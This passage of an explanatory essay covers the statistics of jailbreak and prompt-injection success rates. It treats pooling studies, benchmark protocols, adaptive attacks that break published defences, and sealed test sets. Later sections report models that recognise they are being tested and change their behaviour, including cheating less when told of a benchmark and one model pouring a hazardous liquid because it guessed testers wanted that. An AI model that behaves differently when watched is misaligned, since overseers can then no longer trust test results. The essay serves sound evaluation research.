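None of the six systems has a success rate anywhere near 50%. Three are fairly resistant and three are highly vulnerable, and a developer would want to know which group theirs belongs to. The prediction interval shows that the six studies provide almost no information about a seventh system.

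I² is easier to misread. Suppose three other teams use 10,000 prompts each and get 78%, 80% and 82%. I² is 96%, nearly as high as before, because sampling error is so small that even a two-point difference is large by comparison. But τ is only about 0.12, and for most purposes 80% describes all three systems well. Automated red teaming can produce very large samples, so reviewers should report τ and the prediction interval along with I², or instead of it.

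### Thirty attacks on ten models

Real success rates vary about as much as those in the six-system example. Fang and colleagues ran each of their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models. They used AdvBench prompts and GPT-4o as the judge for all 300 combinations, so differences in prompts or judges can't explain the variation in their results.

The average success rate on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including TAP and AIM, which both have published success rates of 94% on older models. JAIL-CON-CIT has a similar published rate, 92%, but succeeded on 94% of prompts on GPT-5.1.

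The contrast is sharper for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its average attack success rate was 9.1%, the lowest in the grid, and half the attacks never worked. But one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time, so the average understates the risk from an attacker who knows about it.

The attacks' success rates vary just as much from model to model. JAIL-CON-CIT's success rate ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B. Attacks that wrap the request in code or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. But all 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the average of 78.8% is a fair summary for that model.

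Variation like this is a nuisance in a medical meta-analysis, but in red teaming it is often the most useful finding, because developers can use it to decide which attacks to defend against. The variation also makes the average hard to interpret. The 30 attacks aren't a random sample from any population of attacks, so the average depends on which ones the researchers included. Adding 30 more attacks that never work would halve the figure for GPT-5.1 to about 15% without any change in the model. The effect was smaller in Nguyen and colleagues' data, where the eight attacks averaged 68.3% under the keyword rule, but 62.1% when they included the unmodified prompts as a ninth row.

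The comparison in the grid isn't fully equal. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, so some made more attempts than others. GPT-4o was also both judge and target, so it judged its own responses. Neither problem could plausibly create a gap between 0% and 94%, but both could affect the order of attacks with similar rates.

### Shared prompts and shared models

Standard meta-analysis assumes that the errors in different studies are independent. That is reasonable when one team recruits patients in Boston and another in New Jersey, but jailbreak studies often use the same few prompt collections. If AdvBench contains unusually easy requests, every study that uses it will overstate how well attacks work on harmful requests in general.

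Correlated errors can make a pooled estimate much less precise. Suppose 30 studies of equal size use the same prompts, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 30 studies carry about as much information as three independent ones. A reviewer who ignored the correlation would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be. Prompts within a collection can also overlap. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench.

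Hong and colleagues dealt with shared prompts by resampling. They drew 100 prompts at random, with replacement, from their set of 100, and kept each drawn prompt's results for every attack and model together. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the outcomes as their interval. For example, they compared how often attacks turned a safe response into a harmful one in models they could reach only through an interface and in models they ran themselves. The difference was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 1.3.

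This interval covers the uncertainty from drawing different prompts, but not from choosing different models or attacks, which the method holds fixed. Calculating it requires the result for each prompt, so a reviewer who has only the published percentages can't do it.

### Common protocols

One team can run many attacks on many models under the same rules, which avoids having to adjust for differences between papers. An early attempt was the study by Chu and colleagues discussed earlier, later published as JailbreakRadar. GPT-4 counted a response as a success only if it met all three criteria, and its judgments matched human labels on about 95% of 640 responses. The best attack, LAA, averaged an 85% success rate across the models. However, a shared protocol applies its own mistakes to every result, as the problems with the study's baseline and questions showed.

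Two larger efforts followed in 2026. The industry consortium MLCommons ran one of them and released the results in October, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The team chose open-weight models by a written rule based on download counts, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Eight models completed the test. Each received 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first unmodified and then with various known attacks applied. The main measure is the resilience gap, the increase in the share of unsafe responses under attack.

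That share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Here too, the average hides differences between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. Maple, Yucel and colleagues can't say whether those three recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised answers that the judge couldn't read.

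The main weakness is the judge, which missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a sample of 859 responses with human labels. If these error rates held for the full test, the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if every model were perfectly safe, but it marked only 18.65%. Correcting for the errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true unsafe rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The labelled sample probably contained a much smaller share of plain refusals than the full test, so its error rates don't apply to the test as a whole.

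That makes the gap hard to interpret. If nearly all the responses are safe, and the judge wrongly flags responses to attacks about eight percentage points more often than responses to plain requests, its errors alone could produce a gap of 7.57 points. Some baseline figures also rest on very few responses, such as the 1.56% rate for violent crime, which is three out of 192. The team published no margins of error and therefore withheld each model's results for individual types of harm.

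The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against treating the fall to 7.57 as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Comparing results from two versions of the same benchmark can be as confounded as comparing results from two unrelated papers.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with the help of an experienced red-teamer. It tested the attacks on four companies' flagship models with 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, divided equally between five domains.

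Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They call an attack that passes all three stages a universal jailbreak. An attack that truly succeeds 75% of the time would fail the first stage by chance only about 3% of the time.

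| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These differences are too large for chance or judging errors to explain. In a check of 600 human-labeled responses, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Despite the zeros, up to 0.3% of such random combinations could be universal jailbreaks by the rule of three, and more than 100 million combinations are possible. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

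Timm and colleagues turned the test into a minimal standard: developers' safeguards should prevent any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from working reliably. They say that a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use. This fits the evidence well, because failing the test shows that the safeguards can be broken, while passing it shows only that they resist attacks like those tested.

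The three protocols can't be pooled with one another either:

| Protocol | Attacks | Models | Requests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 17 | 8 | 160 | Share of requests on which each attack succeeds |
| MLCommons | 11 reported | 8 | 264 | Increase in the share of unsafe responses |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 combinations | 4 | 360 | Number of attacks that succeed on at least 75% of requests in a domain |

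For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks. Averaging this figure with MLCommons's 18.65% would be meaningless because the MLCommons figure is a share of responses, not attacks. Readers can compare results within each protocol and check whether different protocols lead to similar conclusions. For example, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average in the grid of 30 attacks, and its gap in the MLCommons test was only 3.3 points.

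### What reports need to disclose

Hong and colleagues say that two results are directly comparable only when the model, attack, defence, prompts, judge and all other relevant settings match. Pooling makes the most sense in that case, for example when three teams run the same attack under the same conditions and want a more precise rate. It could also work when the teams differ in one known respect, such as the judge. A reviewer needs enough detail to tell which results match.

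There is a useful model in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It doesn't cover red teaming, but most of its items need only small changes:

| STREAM item | Equivalent for a success rate | Why a reviewer needs it |
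|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | The result for each goal prompt, with its number in the collection | To calculate standard errors and allow for shared prompts |
| Scoring method and agreement between graders | The judge, its instructions, the text it saw, and its error rates on each target | To correct the rates or rejudge the responses |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The same, with the dates of the test | To tell whether two teams tested the same target |
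| Methods for getting the model's best performance | The attack's settings, any assistant model and the number of attempts | To avoid mixing one-shot and best-of-K rates |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | The same, with the method for calculating the interval | To weight the studies |
| Results under other conditions | Every setting that the team tried | To see how typical the headline rate is |
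| A baseline for comparison | Unmodified prompts with the same number of attempts | To separate the attack's effect from repeated sampling |

Of these, the result for each prompt would probably help most, and it takes up only one column in a spreadsheet. With it, a reviewer can match studies that used different parts of the same collection, compare two attacks on the same requests, and resample the prompts as Hong and colleagues did.

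Maple and colleagues, who ran the 36-setting experiment on Mistral-7B, propose two summary measures for teams that try many settings. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is how far the best setting's success rate is from the average, which indicates how typical the headline rate is. Union Coverage is the share of prompts that at least one setting broke, which estimates what an attacker could achieve by trying every setting.

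Safety is a good reason to withhold some details. Maple, Yucel and colleagues keep their attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test, but they let authorised reviewers see the evidence under controlled conditions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive material to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. But a list of which numbered prompts succeeded gives an attacker almost no help, so a team can publish it even when the attack must stay secret.

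## When attackers, developers and models respond to the measurement

Premise 4 of the argument for transfer is that the thing measured stays still while researchers measure it. Red-teaming results can break this premise in four ways:

| Response | What it changes | Statistical assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An attack uses feedback from earlier attempts in the same test | The rate | Attempts are independent |
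| Attackers study a published defence | What a rate from older attacks means | The tested attacks resemble the ones to come |
| Developers train or patch against published attacks | How long the rate stays true | The rate is constant over time, and the test prompts are new to the model |
| A model recognises that it is in a test | What any rate from a test means | Measuring a behaviour doesn't alter it |

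### Attacks that learn from feedback

The best-of-K formula gives every attempt at a goal the same chance of success. That suits an attacker who sends one prompt over and over, but many attacks revise each prompt after seeing the last response. Let hₖ be the probability that attempt k succeeds when every earlier attempt has failed, which statisticians call the hazard. The share of goals broken within K attempts is then:

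1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_K)

If the hazard never changes, this reduces to the best-of-K formula. Three invented attacks, each of which breaks 10% of goals within ten attempts, show how much depends on the hazard. The first can't break any other goals, however long it runs. The second has a constant hazard. The third learns, and its hazard roughly doubles after every ten attempts.

| Attempts | Only the easy goals can break | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles every ten attempts |
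|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 27% | 52% |
| 50 | 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Readers who know only the ten-attempt rate can't tell these attacks apart. A plot of success rate against number of attempts would show the difference. Nguyen and colleagues recommend something similar, asking researchers to report how failures accumulate over repeated interactions.

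Real attacks can succeed early or late. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, one attack revises its prompts in steps. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step. The yield had fallen sharply by the third step, so a longer test would probably not have changed the result much.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern. Their automated attacker tried to extract secret codes from a chatbot's instructions. It sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to plan the next. After 250 attacks, it had fully broken only the chatbot with no defence. When they let it continue, it broke five defences, after roughly 390, 490, 840, 2,470 and 2,770 attacks. Each break came suddenly, in a single round. A developer who stopped at 250 attacks would have seen minor leaks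 and no sign of when the defences would fail.

A combination of several defences that relied on the model leaked only fragments in 5,000 attacks and never a secret code, so Deep and colleagues go too far in concluding that every such defence eventually broke. The only defences with no recorded leaks, in 15,000 attacks, used an output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. But the scoring program counted a leak only when it found that same kind of text in a reply. A reply that disguised the codes could have passed the filter and gone uncounted, and running more attacks would not reveal this weakness because the filter and the scorer share it.

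### Attackers who study a published defence

A developer who tests a new defence on a list of known attacks is using a sample of past attacks. Once attackers learn how the defence works, they write different prompts, and the list no longer represents what the defence will face. Researchers who propose defences have reasons to favour weak attacks, but a static list can mislead even a developer who reports everything.

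The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team exceeded 90% against most of them, and checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm they weren't exploiting scoring errors. One defence had let through 2% of the attacks from a public static set, but it let through 96% of the adaptive attacks. Even the lowest success rates were high, such as 71% against one of the filters.

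Another defence relied on a hidden check. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Knowing about the defence therefore added roughly 19 points. The other 76 points came from searching harder than the original testers had.

These percentages are a poor measure of how difficult the defences were to break. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Attacks could have succeeded more than 90% of the time against both a useless defence and one that made them require 100 times as much effort. On a selected subset of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded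 in 69%. But more than 500 people took part in the competition, so the human result reflects the best attempts of a crowd rather than the performance of a typical person.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven web-browsing models. Most of their prompt injections came from real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, they first tried the original injection unchanged. If it failed, other models rewrote it using feedback from the target, for up to 64 attempts in all. Across the seven models, success rates ranged from 0.49% to 4.00% on the first attempt and from 30.66% to 95.41% within 64 attempts.

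The low figures come from one attempt and the high ones from up to 64, so the gap combines the effects of learning and of trying again. Because tasks probably differ in difficulty, the best-of-K formula applied to the one-attempt rate gives an upper limit on what 64 unchanged attempts could achieve.

| Target | Original injection, one attempt | Upper limit for 64 unchanged attempts | Adapted injection, up to 64 attempts |
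|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

Repetition can't explain the results for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. Their one-attempt rates are based on only five or six successes each, but even at the top of the 95% confidence intervals, 64 repeats would give a success rate of no more than about 56%. For Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, we can't tell from these figures whether feedback helped at all. Chen and colleagues could find out by sending the unchanged injections 64 times.

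The success rate of adapted injections also depends on the attacker's goal. Adapted injections against Sonnet 5 achieved 40.57% of the goals that needed only a misleading answer, but 7.90% of those that required the model to change something in the application it was using.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker a description of each defence and up to 10 rounds of feedback. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against 10 defence setups for one kind of web agent and 91.99% of the time against 11 setups for another. The researchers determined success from page addresses, the agent's actions and request logs, so no judge model could have inflated the rates.

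The mix of attacks on real websites also seems to change. Chen and colleagues dated the injections they collected between September 2025 and September 2026. One common type, role manipulation, rose from 21.4% of new injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. They also point out that the number of distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal grew from 481 to 614 during 2026, but this is weaker evidence because a running total can only rise. About one new injection in 100 brought a new combination in the first half of 2026, and about one in 200 did after that. They might have seen the same pattern if they had kept sampling from an unchanging mix.

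### Developers who train on published attacks

Published attacks tend to succeed less often on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using the same judge throughout. Success rates generally fell with each release, most clearly within a model family. Some small models also had low rates, but only because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks.

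*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) dates its main experiments more precisely, to May 2026. In a later test on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper's four older comparison attacks each scored 0% on 50 AdvBench prompts under two judges. With so few prompts, a true rate of up to about 6% is still possible. The service blocked some of the attacks before they reached the model, so the zeros apply to the service as a whole. The paper's own attack became much less effective but still worked on some prompts.

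Old attacks lose effectiveness at different speeds, and one group of attacks in the grid by Fang and colleagues did slightly better on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4. These comparisons also don't show why a success rate fell, since each new model differs from the last in many ways. But developers do train against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated red-teaming agent and rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure it resists them.

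Attacks that no longer work make poor tests, and replacing them changes what the test measures. To test GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and removed the examples on which all its models were consistently safe, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". Removing easy examples helps to separate good models from better ones, but it also raises every model's failure rate. If a model fails on 2% of a test and the developer removes the 90% of examples that no model fails, the model fails on 20% of the remaining examples.

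Choosing prompts by their results can also exaggerate the newest model's improvement over older ones. Astra's fixed jailbreak test consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says lower scores for those models are therefore expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the prompts that reliably break the older model, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 10% of the time, though the two are equally safe. OpenAI also announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, part of that improvement comes from how the prompts were chosen.

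Half the prompts in the fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This checks whether Astra merely learned to recognise its training attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage over older models. The card's other jailbreak test is fairer in this respect, because its attackers respond over several turns to the model they face. OpenAI reports the results for different numbers of attempts, and a model passes only if it resists every attempt. For prompt injection, the security company Gray Swan used a fixed collection of attacks from earlier in 2026 and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

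### Models that recognise a test

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers usually detect it by reading the model's written reasoning. The testing organisation Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. According to the system card, Apollo therefore believes that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

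Anthropic also looks at the model's internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reports that evaluation awareness shaped a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without both, readers can't tell whether the other results in the system card are too low or too high.

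Comparing episodes with and without test awareness gives one estimate of its effect. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, some of which involve controlling a robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and never arose in deployment, the rate there would be 39%. A test in which half the episodes aroused suspicion would then give 31.5%.

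But this comparison could be confounded. Blatantly dangerous tasks may look more like tests and also be easier to refuse, so the two rates could differ even if suspicion had no effect.

An experiment avoids the problem by changing only what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one sentence telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they come from one task that tempts models to cheat, not from jailbreaks.

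Other studies disagree about how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which increasing or reducing awareness moved models' behaviour in different directions, and another in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on answers. The disagreement may come partly from how awareness is measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six kinds of test for awareness in open models and found their results barely related, so a single headline rate can mislead.

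OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour. It simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53% less often for Astra than for Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Visible awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

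A model that suspects a jailbreak test might refuse more often, or it might comply because it thinks nothing is real, so suspicion could lower or raise the measured success rate. In one *SayDo* episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing, but poured a hazardous liquid after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to. None of these studies measures how much awareness of being tested changes a published jailbreak success rate.

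A larger test doesn't solve this problem. Kaur considers a model that decides it is being tested and then follows a single policy for the whole test. All the results depend on that one decision, so ten thousand refusals may be little better than a handful as evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like a contaminated one, meaning a test the model saw during training.

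### Moving targets in epidemiology

Epidemiologists also study things that change, so it is too simple to contrast a shifting jailbreak rate with a fixed effect of fine particles. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so the cure rate in an old trial may be far higher than the rate today. Flu viruses change so quickly that researchers estimate the vaccine's effectiveness afresh each season. Hospital staff tend to clean their hands more often when they know somebody is watching, much as a model may behave better in a test.

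Even the association found in Boston between outdoor PM2.5 and heart attacks would weaken if officials issued warnings on polluted days and people with heart disease stayed indoors, although the particles would be as harmful as before.

Economists know this last problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. A success rate from a static attack set has the same weakness, because the attacks predate the defence and deploying the defence gives attackers a reason to change their methods.

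Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A low attack success rate on a public benchmark may be a good sign that a model is safe until developers start training to lower that rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with reported near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Red teaming still differs from drug trials because attackers and developers can respond to the published results. Resistant bacteria spread because doctors use the drug, whatever cure rate the trial reported. An attacker can read a paper about a defence, notice what the tests left out and try it the same afternoon. A developer can respond to the published number by training on the prompts behind it, perhaps within days.

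Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests may be the closest parallel outside computing. In 2015 US regulators announced that the company had installed software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and turn on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would have produced more clean results. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which is an argument for checking AI models in real use as well as in tests.

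### Worst cases and dated rates

Security researchers can make a stronger objection than that rates go out of date. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so security depends on the worst case, and no sample of past attacks can estimate that. In symbols, if a is an attack and α(a) is its success rate, the quantity that matters is:

worst case = maximum of α(a) over every attack a that the attacker could use

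Testing gives a lower bound on this maximum, because each new attack can raise the highest rate found so far but never lower it. A defence could stop 9,999 of the 10,000 attacks in a collection and still have a worst case of 100%. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that experiments can't prove a defence robust. Testers can only show that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

The objection is correct about any claim that a system will resist every attacker. But a developer can still estimate how often a particular kind of attacker succeeds, provided it states the date and the attacker's budget and access. Suppose a company recruits 20 experts in November 2026 and gives each 40 hours and an ordinary customer account. They work separately, and three break the safeguard. The estimated success rate is 15% per expert, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. This estimate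 applies to the system as it was that month and to experts like those 20.

With such a rate, the company can repeat the exercise with a similar group of experts to find out whether a new safeguard makes attacks more expensive. The percentages in *The Attacker Moves Second* can't show this, because Nasr and colleagues left cost to future work.

Attackers also share what they find, which limits the usefulness of a rate per expert. If each of 20 outside experts has a 15% chance of success and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. That expert can then publish the attack for everyone else to use. Zhang and colleagues found that successful attacks on one web agent could compromise others without further tuning. The worst case is therefore a better guide than the rate per expert when one success anywhere is enough to cause the harm. The dated rate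 is still useful for estimating how soon the first success will come, and therefore how quickly the developer needs to detect it and repair the system.

### Sealed test sets

Testers can keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. But a secret test set becomes less reliable if the developer sees the attack success rate after every change to the model, because the developer can keep the changes that happen to lower it. After enough rounds the model fits that set, even though nobody outside the testing organisation has read the prompts.

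In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse such a set safely. They had ordinary data analysis in mind, where the sample kept back for the final check is called the holdout. In red teaming, a testing organisation would draw two sets of attack prompts from the same source, give the developer one for practice and seal the other. When the developer asks for the success rate on a new version of the model, the procedure works as follows:

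1. The tester's software calculates the rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates agree within a tolerance, to which the software adds some random noise, the developer receives the practice rate, which it could have calculated itself.
3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the sealed rate with noise added, and the software deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the tester replaces the sealed set.

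Suppose the tolerance is three percentage points. If the rate is 4% on the practice set and 5% on the sealed set, the developer is told 4% and learns almost nothing about the sealed prompts. If heavy training then lowers the practice rate to 1% while the sealed rate is 12%, the developer is told a figure near 12% and loses part of its budget. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single prompt, an idea from differential privacy, a method of protecting individuals' data. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions that can be answered from a sealed set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting.

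The proof assumes that the practice set, the sealed set and the future cases all come from the same unchanging population. So although the procedure can stop a developer from fitting its model to the test, results on a sealed list of last year's attacks still do little to predict results on next year's. The procedure also does not address the problem of a model that recognises the test.

To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, testers must send the prompts to those servers. After the first test, keeping the prompts sealed depends on the developer's promise not to look at them. Testers can avoid this with open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines.

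Testers can also use attacks that first appeared after the developer finished training. Chen and colleagues dated every injection in their collection partly so that others could test a detector only on attacks from after a chosen cutoff. These attacks don't need to be kept secret before the first test, and they reflect some of the ways attackers have changed since the cutoff. Once developers can train on them, testers need a later cutoff and newer attacks.
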